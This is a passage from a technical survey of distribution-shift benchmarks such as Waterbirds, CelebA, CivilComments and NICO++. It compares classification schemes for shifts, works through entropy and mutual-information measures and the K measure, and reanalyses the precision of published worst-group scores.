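| PACS | Style, such as photo or sketch | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | Style | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Office-Home | Style | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| NICO | Surroundings of animals and vehicles | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | Link between gender and hair colour | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected test images | 0.01 | 0.49 |
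| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and digit | 0.00 | 0.55 |

Most datasets lie close to one axis, but the exact values are less reliable. The estimate of diversity shift for Camelyon17 was 1.07, with an error of 0.80, although the true value cannot exceed 1. With a different network, one estimate for PACS reached 2.68. ImageNet-V2 has only about ten images per class, which is very few for estimating a separate density for each class. The CelebA figure is for a version that Ye and colleagues resampled to contain equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, which removes the usual class imbalance.

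### Which methods beat ordinary training on each axis

Ye and colleagues then compared ERM with 15 other methods on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. A method gained a point for each dataset where its accuracy was above ERM's error bar and lost a point for each where it was below. Only five methods had a positive total for either type of shift, and none did for both.

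| Method | Diversity score | Correlation score | PACS | Terra Incognita | Colored MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0 | 0 | 81.5% | 42.6% | 29.9% | 87.2% |
| RSC | +2 | −1 | 82.8% | 43.6% | 28.6% | 85.9% |
| MMD | +2 | −1 | 81.7% | 38.3% | 50.7% | 86.0% |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 | 81.6% | 42.3% | 30.5% | 85.8% |
| VREx | −1 | +1 | 81.8% | 40.7% | 56.3% | 87.3% |
| Group DRO | −1 | +1 | 80.4% | 36.8% | 32.5% | 87.5% |

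RSC suppresses the features a network relies on most, MMD makes features similar across training environments, and SagNet is meant to make predictions independent of image style. VREx penalizes differences in loss between environments. Group DRO here minimizes loss on the worst training environment rather than on the worst combination of label and attribute.

This is weaker evidence for two separate kinds of method than the scores suggest. VREx and Group DRO have positive scores on correlation shift only because of Colored MNIST. On CelebA and NICO, they were within ERM's error bar. MMD gained 21 points of accuracy on Colored MNIST, but its score on correlation shift is negative because it lost smaller amounts on the other two datasets. On PACS, ERM's error bar was so narrow that SagNet gained a point for being 0.1 percentage points better. For Colored MNIST and CelebA, Ye and colleagues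 tuned the methods on data resembling the test set, but for PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, they used data resembling the training set. The two halves of the comparison therefore differ in more than the type of shift.

An extra test on ImageNet-V2 did match the prediction. ERM was the most accurate at 32.4%, ahead of CORAL, SagNet and RSC, all of which had scored at least as high as ERM on the diversity axis. The best-supported result is that none of the 15 methods reliably beat ERM on both kinds of dataset.

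### Whether the relation between input and label changes

Another common scheme divides shifts by which probability changes. Jiang and Teney distinguish covariate shift, label shift and spurious correlation, which they treat as a change in P(y ∣ x) caused by an unreliable attribute. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses only two categories: *X-shifts*, in which P(x) changes, and *Y∣X-shifts*, in which P(y ∣ x) changes.

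Under this scheme, a dataset's classification can depend on how clear its inputs are. For the blurred bird photo, a spurious correlation changed the probability of "waterbird", so the shift is a Y∣X-shift. If the photo shows the bird clearly, the probability is 0 or 1 whatever the background, and the same change in group sizes is purely an X-shift. Waterbirds may therefore be a Y∣X-shift in Jiang and Teney's scheme and an X-shift in Liu and colleagues' scheme. Liu and colleagues expect Y∣X-shifts to be less common in image data, because people label images by looking at them.

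Tabular data is different because it often lacks variables that affect the outcome. Two people with the same education, age and occupation may have different chances of a high income if one lives in California and the other in Puerto Rico, because the local economies differ. A model that predicts well in one place may have to predict badly in the other, and reweighting the recorded groups cannot fix this.

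Liu and colleagues tested 22 methods on census and traffic data, mostly by moving models between places. They examined 169 pairs of training and test populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, and split each fall into a part due to X-shift and a part due to Y∣X-shift. The paper gives two different figures for the share of pairs that were mainly Y∣X-shifts, 80% and 87.2%. Between California and Puerto Rico, accuracy in predicting income fell by 10.3 points, and 89% of the fall came from Y∣X-shift. Liu and colleagues also created a shift from younger to older people within California, where accuracy fell by 11.2 points and none of the fall came from Y∣X-shift.

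The distinction also affects how well a model's accuracy on the training population predicts its accuracy on the test population. Training-population accuracy explained 84% of the variation in test-population accuracy for the shift in age, but only 19% between California and Puerto Rico. The ranking of methods also varied from one Y∣X-shift to another. Popular tabular benchmarks on demographic groups contain little Y∣X-shift. When Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest group (such as white men) and tested them on the smallest (such as non-white women), the models did nearly as well as those trained on the smallest group.

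*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the same study, extended it to 45 methods and 172 pairs. Y∣X-shifts were still the most common, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y∣X-Shifts* (2024) points out that the training data may contain little information about the new relation between X and Y, so it uses a language model to add outside information about the setting.

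### How the schemes correspond

The table maps each scheme onto the four types, with attribute generalization split into its two cases.

| Basic type | Wiles and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Jiang and Teney | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Spurious correlation | Correlation shift | Spurious correlation | **No fixed match:** Y∣X-shift if the input leaves doubt about the label, otherwise X-shift |
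| Attribute imbalance, same skew in every class | Low-data drift | **No match:** scores zero on both axes | Covariate shift | X-shift |
| Class imbalance | **Partial match:** low-data drift in the label, which they did not test | **No match:** reweighting removes it | Label shift | **No fixed match:** as for spurious correlation |
| Attribute generalization, missing value | Unseen data shift, if training has at least two other values | Diversity shift | Extreme covariate shift | X-shift |
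| Attribute generalization, missing pair | **Partial match:** an extreme spurious correlation | Correlation shift | **Partial match:** a mixture of covariate shift and spurious correlation | **No fixed match:** as for spurious correlation |
| Labels needed besides the class | Attribute values | Environment of each example | Attribute values, or estimates of them | Source or target population of each example |

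Conversely, a Y∣X-shift caused by an unrecorded variable fits none of the four types, because those types assume that the core features and the attribute describe the input completely and that the core features are stable. If someone recorded the missing variable, such as the state of the local economy, it could define new groups, and the shift might then be a change in their proportions.

Yang and colleagues, Wiles and colleagues, and Jiang and Teney all need group labels to measure or construct their shifts. They do not need a sample of the test data, because they assume that its groups or attribute values are balanced. Ye and colleagues and Liu and colleagues do not need group labels, but they need labelled examples from the population where the model will be used.

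## Measuring which shifts a dataset contains

A table of group counts is enough to measure three of the four types of shift and to detect the fourth. In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues use one measure for each type, built from two standard quantities. In the formulas, Y is the label, A is the attribute, and every p is a share of the training data.

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable a variable is:

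H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A label that splits the data into two equal halves has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label that every example shares has an entropy of 0.

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(A;Y) = Σ p(y, a) log [p(y, a) / (p(y) p(a))]

The sum runs over all groups. The product p(y) p(a) is the share a group would have if label and attribute were independent. In that case every logarithm is 0, so the sum is 0.

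| Type of shift | Measure | Formula | Value with no shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Normalized mutual information | 2 I(A;Y) / (H(A) + H(Y)) | 0 |
| Attribute imbalance | Normalized entropy of the attribute | H(A) / log(number of attribute values) | 1 |
| Class imbalance | Normalized entropy of the label | H(Y) / log(number of labels) | 1 |
| Attribute generalization | Check for missing groups | Does any group in the test data have no training examples? | No |

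All three numbers lie between 0 and 1. *High* mutual information indicates a spurious correlation, while *low* entropy indicates an imbalance.

### The calculation for Waterbirds

*ExMap* lists 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water in the Waterbirds training set. These counts add up to 4,795, the same total that Sagawa and colleagues give for the dataset they made.

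Of these images, 3,682 (76.8%) show landbirds and 1,113 (23.2%) show waterbirds, so

H(Y) = −0.768 log₂ 0.768 − 0.232 log₂ 0.232 = 0.29 + 0.49 = 0.78 bits

The background is land in 3,554 images (74.1%) and water in 1,241 (25.9%), so

H(A) = −0.741 log₂ 0.741 − 0.259 log₂ 0.259 = 0.32 + 0.50 = 0.82 bits

Label and attribute have two values each, and log₂ 2 = 1, so the normalized entropies are also 0.78 and 0.82.

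The mutual information has one term per group:

| Group | Actual share | Share if unrelated | log₂ of the ratio | Actual share × log₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.730 | 0.569 | 0.358 | 0.261 |
| Landbird on water | 0.038 | 0.199 | −2.373 | −0.091 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.012 | 0.172 | −3.881 | −0.045 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.220 | 0.060 | 1.876 | 0.413 |
| **Sum** | | | | **0.538** |

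If bird type and background were unrelated, about 825 images would show a waterbird on land, instead of 56. The mutual information is 0.54 bits, so knowing the background reduces the uncertainty about the label from 0.78 bits to 0.24. The normalized mutual information is 2 × 0.538 / (0.782 + 0.825) = 0.67.

The SubpopBench paper gives the mutual information as 0.37, which is 0.538 bits converted to *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (0.538 × 0.693 = 0.373). But it gives the entropies in bits, so putting its printed numbers into the formula produces a normalized value of 0.46. The paper's own normalized value, 0.67, is correct, because the unit cancels if all three quantities use the same one.

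The last check is quick. All four test groups also occur in the training data, so Waterbirds has no attribute generalization.

### How to read the numbers

The six imaginary sets of 1,000 bird pictures from the earlier sections show how the measures behave when each shift occurs alone.

| Training data | Normalized mutual information | Normalized attribute entropy | Normalized label entropy | Missing group |
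|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Spurious correlation | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Attribute imbalance | 0 | 0.29 | 1 | No |
| Class imbalance | 0 | 1 | 0.29 | No |
| Land never seen | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Waterbirds on land never seen | 0.34 | 0.81 | 1 | Yes |

In the fifth row, the number of attribute values has to include land, even though land is absent from the training data. Otherwise the calculation would divide 0 by log 1, which is 0, and the result would be undefined.

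Real datasets are harder to interpret because the measures affect one another. Suppose 95% of each class has its usual background. If the classes are equally common, the normalized mutual information is 0.71. In Waterbirds, where 23% of the birds are waterbirds, it is 0.67. If only 1% were waterbirds, it would be 0.18, even though 95% of each class would still have its usual background. Yang and colleagues also report Cramér's V, a measure of association based on the chi-squared test, which would fall from 0.90 with equally common classes to 0.38 with 1% waterbirds. CXRMultisite is a set of chest X-rays in which 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy patients from another. Its normalized mutual information is only 0.13 because pneumonia is very rare in it. When one class is rare, it helps to look also at the share of each class that has each attribute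 value.

The attribute entropy has a similar problem. It depends on how common each background is overall, whereas the formal definition of attribute imbalance concerns the skew within each class. Waterbirds' value of 0.82 mostly reflects the surplus of landbirds. If the classes were equally common and 95% of each still appeared on the matching background, the entropy would be 1.

Entropy can also be high when one value is much rarer than the others. If nine classes each make up 11% of a dataset and a tenth makes up 1%, the normalized entropy is still 0.97, even though worst-group accuracy may depend entirely on the tenth class. Yang and colleagues also report the difference between the largest and smallest share, but here it is only 0.10. The size of the smallest group is more informative than either measure.

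The first three measures also don't use the test data, although every type of shift is defined as a difference between training and test data. In the Waterbirds test set, the backgrounds are equally common and unrelated to the label, so the attribute entropy is 1 and the mutual information is 0. But the class frequencies are almost the same as in training, and the label entropy is slightly lower, at 0.76. Class imbalance still matters for the usual score, worst-group accuracy, because a small group can determine the result as easily as a large one.

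Finally, the counts depend on the accuracy of the annotations. If annotators had recorded the wrong background for a random 5% of the Waterbirds training images, the normalized mutual information would be about 0.50 instead of 0.67, even though the images and what a network could learn from them would be the same.

### What the counts leave out

Even perfect annotations would not show whether a model can use the attribute. Replacing every background in Waterbirds with random noise, while keeping the old annotations, would leave all the counts unchanged but remove the shortcut. Covering the birds with noise instead would also leave the counts unchanged, but the background would be almost the only clue left.

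Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't account for how easily a model can infer the attribute from the input. They expect most of the attributes in their datasets, such as backgrounds and words, to be easy to infer.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) introduces Animals vs. Plants, a dataset whose attribute is hard to detect. It contains photographs from Asia and Europe, with the continent as the attribute. Its group sizes match those of Waterbirds exactly, so every count-based measure has the same value for both datasets. But a simple linear classifier trained on the features of a standard image network could not recognize the continent better than chance, although a similar classifier did much better at telling animals from plants. A network can therefore hardly rely on the continent to classify these images.

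The difficulty of the real task also matters, because a network is less likely to use the background if the birds are easy to tell apart. Bell and colleagues therefore wanted a measure that depends on the strength of the correlation, how easily a model learns the attribute, and how easily it learns the label.

### K: comparing two trained models

Their measure, K, compares two networks of the same design. One is an ordinary ERM model, which can use the spurious correlation. The other is a *reweighted* model, whose training penalizes using that correlation by giving each example a weight of N/n, where N is the size of the training set and n is the size of the example's group. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land has a weight of 4,795/56, or about 86, and a landbird on land has a weight of about 1.4. All four groups then have the same total weight.

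K is the logarithm of how much better the reweighted model explains the worst group in the test data:

K = log [P(labels of the worst group ∣ its inputs, reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group ∣ its inputs, ERM model)]

Suppose the ERM model gives the correct label a probability of 20% for each waterbird on land, and the reweighted model gives it 60%. Averaged over the images, K is ln(0.6/0.2) = ln 3, or about 1.1. K is 0 if the two models do equally well and negative if the reweighted model does worse.

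Bell and colleagues report a K of 1.32 for Waterbirds and 0.22 for Animals vs. Plants. Their formula doesn't mention averaging, but the published values are probably averages, because 1.32 would be a negligible difference if it were a total over hundreds of images. If they are averages, the reweighted model typically gives the correct label 3.7 times as much probability as the ERM model does on Waterbirds.

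K measures a difference between two models, so it is a poor measure of how hard the worst group is overall. It is 0 whether both models give the correct labels a probability of 90% or both give them 30%. Bell and colleagues call K a Bayes factor, but a standard Bayes factor averages over the possible parameters of each model, while K compares two particular trained networks.

### Tests on altered datasets

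Bell and colleagues tested whether K responds as it should by altering one property of a dataset at a time. They first varied the strength of the correlation by generating new versions of Waterbirds and choosing different subsets of CelebA with the same total size. K rose with the correlation in both datasets.

They then added random noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds. K fell as the noise increased, as expected if the background was becoming less useful. They also tried a plain grey background, because networks can memorize noise, and got a result equivalent to that of complete noise. In a version of Waterbirds where background and label were unrelated, adding noise to the background did not lower K.

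Adding noise to the birds had the opposite effect and raised K, because the background became more useful by comparison. The birds' outlines remained visible even at high noise levels, so the experiment did not test what happens when all evidence for the label disappears. Mutual information could not detect noise in either the birds or the background.

Bell and colleagues also made Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds and the same group sizes. Its K was 1.32, the same as for Waterbirds, which is reassuring because the two datasets differ only in their backgrounds.

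The choice of training method and settings made little difference to how datasets compared. Replacing the reweighted model with one trained by Group DRO gave values of K that had a correlation of 0.97 with the originals. Changing the learning rate or batch size for both models at once gave correlations above 0.9. Datasets with a high K under one setting therefore tend to have a high K under another, though the values themselves can differ.

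### Limits of K

Calculating K requires group labels for the training data, to set the weights, and for the test data, to find the worst group. Errors in these labels make K less useful. When Bell and colleagues randomly changed some background annotations in Waterbirds, K became less able to detect the spurious correlation. Wrongly annotated images can make up much of a small group, and reweighting would then give these ordinary images a large weight.

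K also depends on the kind of model used. Bell and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image network, for images and BERT, a language model, for text, and they warn against comparing values between the two. For the same reason, anyone using a different image network should recalculate K for every dataset in the comparison rather than rely on the published values.

Another limitation is that K can be high without any spurious correlation, because weighting by group size also corrects class imbalance. In the earlier example of class imbalance, where the background was irrelevant, the blurred photo had about a 10% probability of showing a waterbird, compared with 67% with balanced data. On waterbirds that look like this, K would be log 7, or about 1.9. CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, may be a real case. Its classes are very unequal, and its K is 1.35, slightly higher than that of Waterbirds,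 although the normalized mutual information between its attributes and labels is below 0.001. Comparing the group-weighted model with a model weighted only by class could separate the two effects.

K also measures attribute generalization poorly, because reweighting cannot add weight to a group with no training examples. Both models may fail on that group, which would leave K close to 0.

*Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) proposes a measure that does not require training a classifier. It estimates the *unique information* in the background, meaning information about the label that the core features do not contain. The paper relates this quantity to the worst-group accuracy of several training methods. But the user first has to identify the core and spurious features, and a small change in the data can greatly change the estimate.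 The measure also has the same theoretical problem as Yang and colleagues' definition of spurious correlation. If the bird fully determines the label, the background has no unique information about it, so a positive estimate for such a dataset must come from estimation error or from details of the bird that the estimator failed to capture.

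## Which type of shift each popular dataset tests

SubpopBench contains twelve datasets. Yang and colleagues assign each one a main type of shift, with three datasets per type, and also list the other types it contains. They average results within each main type, so a claim such as "this method helps against spurious correlations" depends on which datasets are in that group.

The table combines these assignments with the measures from the previous section. Bell and colleagues calculated K for eight of the twelve datasets. K compares a reweighted model with an ERM model on the worst group. Their values for CivilComments and MultiNLI come from a language model, so they are not comparable with the others, which come from an image network.

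| Dataset | Main type | Also contains | Smallest training group | Normalized mutual information | Attribute entropy | Label entropy | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | – | 196 (8.6%) | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance | 56 (1.2%) | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.32 |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation | Class imbalance | 1,387 (0.9%) | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 2.39 |
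| CivilComments | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | 1,003 (0.7%) | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | – | 1,521 (0.7%) | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.99 | −0.15 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | – | 7,846 (2.6%) | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.97 | – |
| CXRMultisite | Class imbalance | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance | 574 (0.2%) | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.12 | – |
| MIMICNotes | Class imbalance | – | 676 (4.2%) | < 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.45 | – |
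| CheXpert | Class imbalance | Attribute imbalance | 506 (0.3%) | < 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 1.35 |
| ImageNetBG | Attribute generalization | – | No group labels | – | – | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| Living17 | Attribute generalization | – | No group labels | – | – | 1.00 | – |
| NICO++ | Attribute generalization | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.98 | −0.47 |

Both entropies are normalized, so 1 means perfectly balanced. Yang and colleagues call the main type the "most dominant" one but give no numerical rule for choosing it. The secondary types don't follow a single cutoff either. Yang and colleagues list class imbalance for NICO++, which has a label entropy of 0.98, but not for MIMIC-CXR, which is slightly less balanced at 0.97.

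### Spurious correlation: MetaShift, Waterbirds and CelebA

The task in MetaShift is to tell cats from dogs, and the attribute is whether the setting is indoors or outdoors. Cats are more often indoors and dogs more often outdoors. MetaShift is the only one of the three datasets with no other type of shift, but its correlation between animal and setting is fairly weak. The published group sizes and proportions imply that about 80% of the photos of one animal and 61% of the photos of the other have the expected setting, compared with 95% for both kinds of bird in Waterbirds. MetaShift's K of 0.18 means that the reweighted model gives the correct label only about 1.2 times as much probability as the ERM model does.

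MetaShift is also small, with 874 test images. Some methods had a worst-group accuracy of 81.5%, 83.1% or 84.6% with no variation between runs. These figures match 53, 54 and 55 correct answers out of 65, so the smallest test group may have 65 photos. If it does, one photo changes that group's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. In Yang and colleagues' main comparison, 13 of 17 methods scored between 81.0% and 83.6%, a difference of less than two photos.

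The Waterbirds dataset combines spurious correlation, class imbalance and attribute imbalance. Its correlation between bird type and background is by far the strongest in the suite, while its attribute imbalance is mostly a by-product of having more landbirds than waterbirds. Waterbirds on land have a misleading background, belong to the rarer class and appear in only 56 training images, so a better score on them doesn't show which of these problems a method has fixed.

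In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and the attribute is gender. It is the most puzzling of the three datasets because it has the highest K of all eight, 2.39, but a normalized mutual information of only 0.11, a sixth of the value for Waterbirds. This K means that the reweighted model gives the correct label about 11 times as much probability as the ERM model does, compared with 3.7 times for Waterbirds.

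The group sizes explain most of the discrepancy. About 15% of the people in CelebA are blond. Women make up about 94% of the blond people and 52% of everyone else, so for most faces, gender provides little information about hair colour, and the mutual information is low. Gender matters a great deal for blond men, because only 2% of the men in the training set are blond, compared with 24% of the women.

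Mutual information averages over the whole dataset, while K and worst-group accuracy depend on one group. A more relevant comparison is the odds of the correct label for the smallest group, before the model looks at the bird or the hair:

| | Waterbirds: waterbird, given a land background | CelebA: blond, given a man |
|---|---|---|
| Odds from class frequencies alone | 1 to 3.3 | 1 to 5.7 |
| Effect of the attribute | Divides the odds by 19 | Divides the odds by 8.4 |
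| Combined odds | 1 to 62 | 1 to 48 |

The two datasets are similar on this measure. The attribute has a smaller effect in CelebA, but class imbalance makes up for much of the difference, so CelebA's high K reflects both class imbalance and spurious correlation. If CelebA had equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, and the share of women within each class stayed the same, its normalized mutual information would be about 0.20 instead of 0.11.

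Two of the three "spurious correlation" datasets contain substantial class imbalance, and the third has a weak correlation. A method could therefore raise its average score on these datasets partly by correcting for class imbalance.

Bell and colleagues also object to CelebA on ethical grounds and think nobody should use it for benchmarking. Its gender labels are an outside annotator's binary judgment, and they argue that linking these labels to hair colour reinforces views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people.

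### Attribute imbalance: CivilComments, MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR

The task in CivilComments is to identify toxic internet comments. The attribute is which of eight identities a comment mentions: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, another religion, Black or White. These eight are fairly evenly distributed, with a normalized entropy of 0.93. The labels are much less balanced, at 0.67, because the rarer class makes up about 17% of the comments. By the suite's measures, CivilComments is a stronger test of class imbalance than of attribute imbalance. Its K of 1.00 doesn't show which shift causes the difficulty, because weighting by group size corrects both.

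The task in MultiNLI is to judge how two sentences relate, and the attribute is whether the pair contains negation words. Only about 7% of pairs do, so the attribute entropy is 0.37, the lowest in the table. The three classes are almost exactly equal in size.

Researchers often use MultiNLI as a test of spurious correlation because negation suggests a contradiction. The published group sizes and Cramér's V imply that negation words occur in about 16% of contradictions and in only 2% to 3% of the pairs in each of the other classes. A pair that contains a negation word is therefore a contradiction about three quarters of the time. The normalized mutual information between negation and class is only 0.04, but this is mainly because negation is rare, so the low value is weak evidence against using the dataset this way.

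In MultiNLI, a negation word multiplies the odds of "contradiction" over "entailment" by about 7, close to the factor of 8.4 for gender in CelebA. MultiNLI therefore contains a misleading clue, but the clue affects few examples and there is no class imbalance to make it worse. The dataset also isn't a case of pure attribute imbalance, because the share of examples with a negation word differs between classes.

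Penalizing the correlation does not seem to help, since K is −0.15. Taken literally, this K means that the reweighted model gave the correct labels in the worst group about 14% less probability than the ERM model did. But when Yang and colleagues provided group labels, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 66.8% to 76.0%, although simple reweighting reached only 68.8%.

The training settings might explain part of this disagreement. Bell and colleagues give a single learning rate of 0.001 for the models they used to compute K. Yang and colleagues tried rates no higher than 0.0001 for BERT, the language model in both studies. If Bell and colleagues used their stated rate for text as well as images, the negative K may reflect poorly trained models. Bell and colleagues also stress that MultiNLI's creators designed it to test language understanding, and that they are criticizing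 its use for a different purpose.

MIMIC-CXR comes closest to pure attribute imbalance. It contains chest X-rays from a hospital in Boston, and the task is to decide whether the patient has no illness. The attribute combines race (White, Black or Other) with gender, giving six values. It is almost unrelated to the label, and the two labels are split about 60/40.

Even the smallest group in MIMIC-CXR has 7,846 training images, more than the entire Waterbirds training set. If rare attribute values do harm mainly because the model has too few examples of them, this dataset is unlikely to reveal much of that harm. Balancing methods that bring only small gains here could still help when examples are scarce.

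Yang and colleagues split the images at random, so the group proportions also do not change between training and test. The dataset tests subpopulation shift only because it is scored by worst-group accuracy, which does not depend on how common each group is.

### Class imbalance: MIMICNotes, CheXpert and CXRMultisite

MIMICNotes mainly tests class imbalance. The task is to predict whether a patient will die, using clinical notes from the first 48 hours of a hospital stay. The model doesn't see the text, only 5,000 numbers based on the notes' word frequencies. The rarer outcome makes up about 10% of the data, while the attribute, gender, is nearly balanced and almost unrelated to the label.

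CheXpert contains chest X-rays from Stanford, with the same task and the same six attribute values as MIMIC-CXR. But one label covers about 90% of the images in CheXpert, compared with 60% in MIMIC-CXR, so the two datasets have different main types of shift. The type of shift depends on data collection and labelling as well as the task.

CheXpert's attribute is also less balanced than MIMIC-CXR's, with an entropy of 0.85 compared with 0.90. Class and attribute imbalance together make some groups very small. The smallest in CheXpert has 506 of the 167,093 images, so a method that balances only the classes still leaves some patients very poorly represented.

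CXRMultisite combines images from both hospitals, and the task is to detect pneumonia. Its makers deliberately selected the images to create the 90/10 correlation between hospital and diagnosis. Yet Yang and colleagues assign it to class imbalance. The approximate group sizes show why:

| Training images | Hospital with most of the healthy patients | Hospital with most of the pneumonia patients |
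|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 299,089 | About 33,300 |
| Pneumonia | 574 | About 5,200 |

Fewer than 2% of the images show pneumonia. Even at the hospital with most of the pneumonia patients, healthy patients outnumber them by more than 6 to 1. A model given only the hospital would therefore be most accurate if it predicted "healthy" for everyone.

(The paper says that most of the healthy patients came from CheXpert. But the largest group contains more images than the whole of CheXpert, so the description probably has the two hospitals the wrong way round.)

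The spurious correlation becomes visible once a method corrects the class imbalance. Balanced softmax (BSoftmax) does this by adjusting the training loss for the number of examples in each class. After this adjustment, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of one label or the other, depending on the hospital. The next table compares models trained with ERM and BSoftmax against two simple rules. One rule always predicts "healthy", and the other predicts pneumonia for every patient at the hospital with most of the pneumonia cases. The ERM and BSoftmax results come from Yang and colleagues' tests with group labels available.

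| Score | Always "healthy" | ERM | Hospital only | BSoftmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all test images | 98.3% | 98.3% | 90% | 89.1% |
| Average of the two class accuracies | 50% | 50.0% | 90% | 90.0% |
| Average of the four group accuracies | 50% | 50.0% | 50% | 50.4% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 0.0% | 0% | 0.5% |

ERM has the same scores as a model that never detects pneumonia. BSoftmax looks far better by class, but its scores almost exactly match those of the hospital-only rule, so it appears to rely on the hospital instead of detecting pneumonia. Class averages would hide this, because 90% of the patients in each class are at the expected hospital. CXRMultisite therefore tests class imbalance first, and then spurious correlation for any method that overcomes the imbalance.

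### Attribute generalization: ImageNetBG, Living17 and NICO++

ImageNetBG and Living17 have no attribute labels, so Yang and colleagues treat each class as a group. "Worst-group accuracy" on these datasets is therefore worst-class accuracy, which is not directly comparable with worst-group accuracy on datasets whose groups combine a label and an attribute.

In ImageNetBG, models sort photographs into nine broad classes. The training photos have their original backgrounds, while the test images show objects on backgrounds from other photos. The classes serve as the groups, so each group has about 450 of the 4,050 test images. Every group contains many different backgrounds, so the worst-group score can identify a class the model classifies poorly but not which backgrounds cause the errors. Labeling each test image with the class its background came from would give 81 combinations of object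 and background, with about 50 images each. A worst-group score over these combinations would be much more like the Waterbirds score in what it measures.

ImageNetBG may not test attribute generalization at all. The exact backgrounds in the test images are new, but grass, water and sky presumably all appear in the training photos. The test images pair them with different objects. According to Bell and colleagues, the creators of the original data intended the background to be correlated with the class. The shift is therefore at least partly a spurious correlation.

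The K of −0.01 is inconclusive because, without attribute labels, reweighting can only balance the classes, and the nine classes are already equal in size. Every image then has the same weight, so the reweighted model is effectively another ERM model. In Yang and colleagues' main results, ERM and three methods that weight examples by class frequency all score 76.8% on ImageNetBG and 27.7% on Living17, whose classes are also balanced.

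Living17, from the BREEDS collection, has 17 classes of living things, with different subclasses of each in the training and test images. The subclass is a natural way to define groups, and ImageNet's original labels already record it. But it is not an attribute in the usual sense, because it fully determines the label, whereas a water background can appear with either kind of bird. Treating the subclass as an attribute would therefore produce a very high mutual information even though the correlation is not spurious. If each class had two equally common subclasses in training, for example, the normalized value would be 0.89.

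Living17 also violates an assumption behind the four types, that the core features stay the same. The features that identify a dog differ between Labradors and poodles, so a model that ignores every background may still fail on an unfamiliar breed. The test set has 1,700 images across 17 classes, so each class accuracy is an average over about 100 images of unfamiliar subclasses.

NICO++, which does have attribute labels, contains 60 classes of objects, plants and animals in six contexts (autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water). All six contexts occur in the training data, but some pairs of class and context do not. The three datasets for attribute generalization therefore test different problems: familiar objects on new backgrounds, new subclasses, and new combinations of known classes and contexts.

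### How small the test groups in NICO++ are

Some scores on NICO++ are suspiciously neat. In Yang and colleagues' main results, a method that reweights classes has a worst-group accuracy of 25.0% in all three runs, and two classifier retraining methods each score 33.3% in all three.

Yang and colleagues set aside 25 validation images and 50 test images for each pair of class and context and used the rest for training, so pairs with fewer than 75 images have no training images. With 60 classes and six contexts, there are 360 pairs, which would give 18,000 test images if every pair had 50. The test set has only 17,483, so at least 11 pairs have fewer than 50.

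A group of 50 images cannot produce a score of 25.0% or 33.3%, because each image is worth 2 percentage points. In a single group, 25.0% requires a group size divisible by 4, and 33.3% requires one divisible by 3. A large group, such as one with 48 images, could produce both scores, but it would be surprising for three separately trained networks to get the same number right so often. One correct answer out of three or four is a more natural explanation.

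The less tidy averages also fit a small set of possible scores:

| Method | Published worst-group accuracy | Three runs that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 35.0 ± 4.1 | 40%, 40%, 25% |
| Mixup | 30.0 ± 4.1 | 40%, 25%, 25% |
| Group DRO | 31.1 ± 0.9 | 33.3%, 30%, 30% |
| BSoftmax | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 40%, 33.3%, 33.3% |

The reconstruction assumes that the number after ± is the standard error of the mean, which fits these results better than the standard deviation the paper mentions. If the reconstruction is right, the 5-point difference between ERM and Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, comes from a single run scoring 25% instead of 40%.

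A separate comparison of pretrained networks shows the same pattern. Of its 66 worst-group scores on NICO++, 19 are exactly 40.0%. That score is possible with 50 images, but there is no obvious reason why so many different models would get exactly 20 right. Other scores, such as 46.0% and 48.0%, look as if they came from full groups.

Any pair with fewer than 50 test images has no training images, so these low scores come from missing combinations, as intended, but they are very imprecise. Suppose ten such groups had four photos each, and a model's true accuracy was 60% on every group. The chance of it getting at most one of the four photos right in a given group is about 18%. If the results for the groups were independent, the chance that at least one group would score 25% or lower would be about 86%. The published worst-group accuracy could therefore be far below the model's true accuracy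 on every group.

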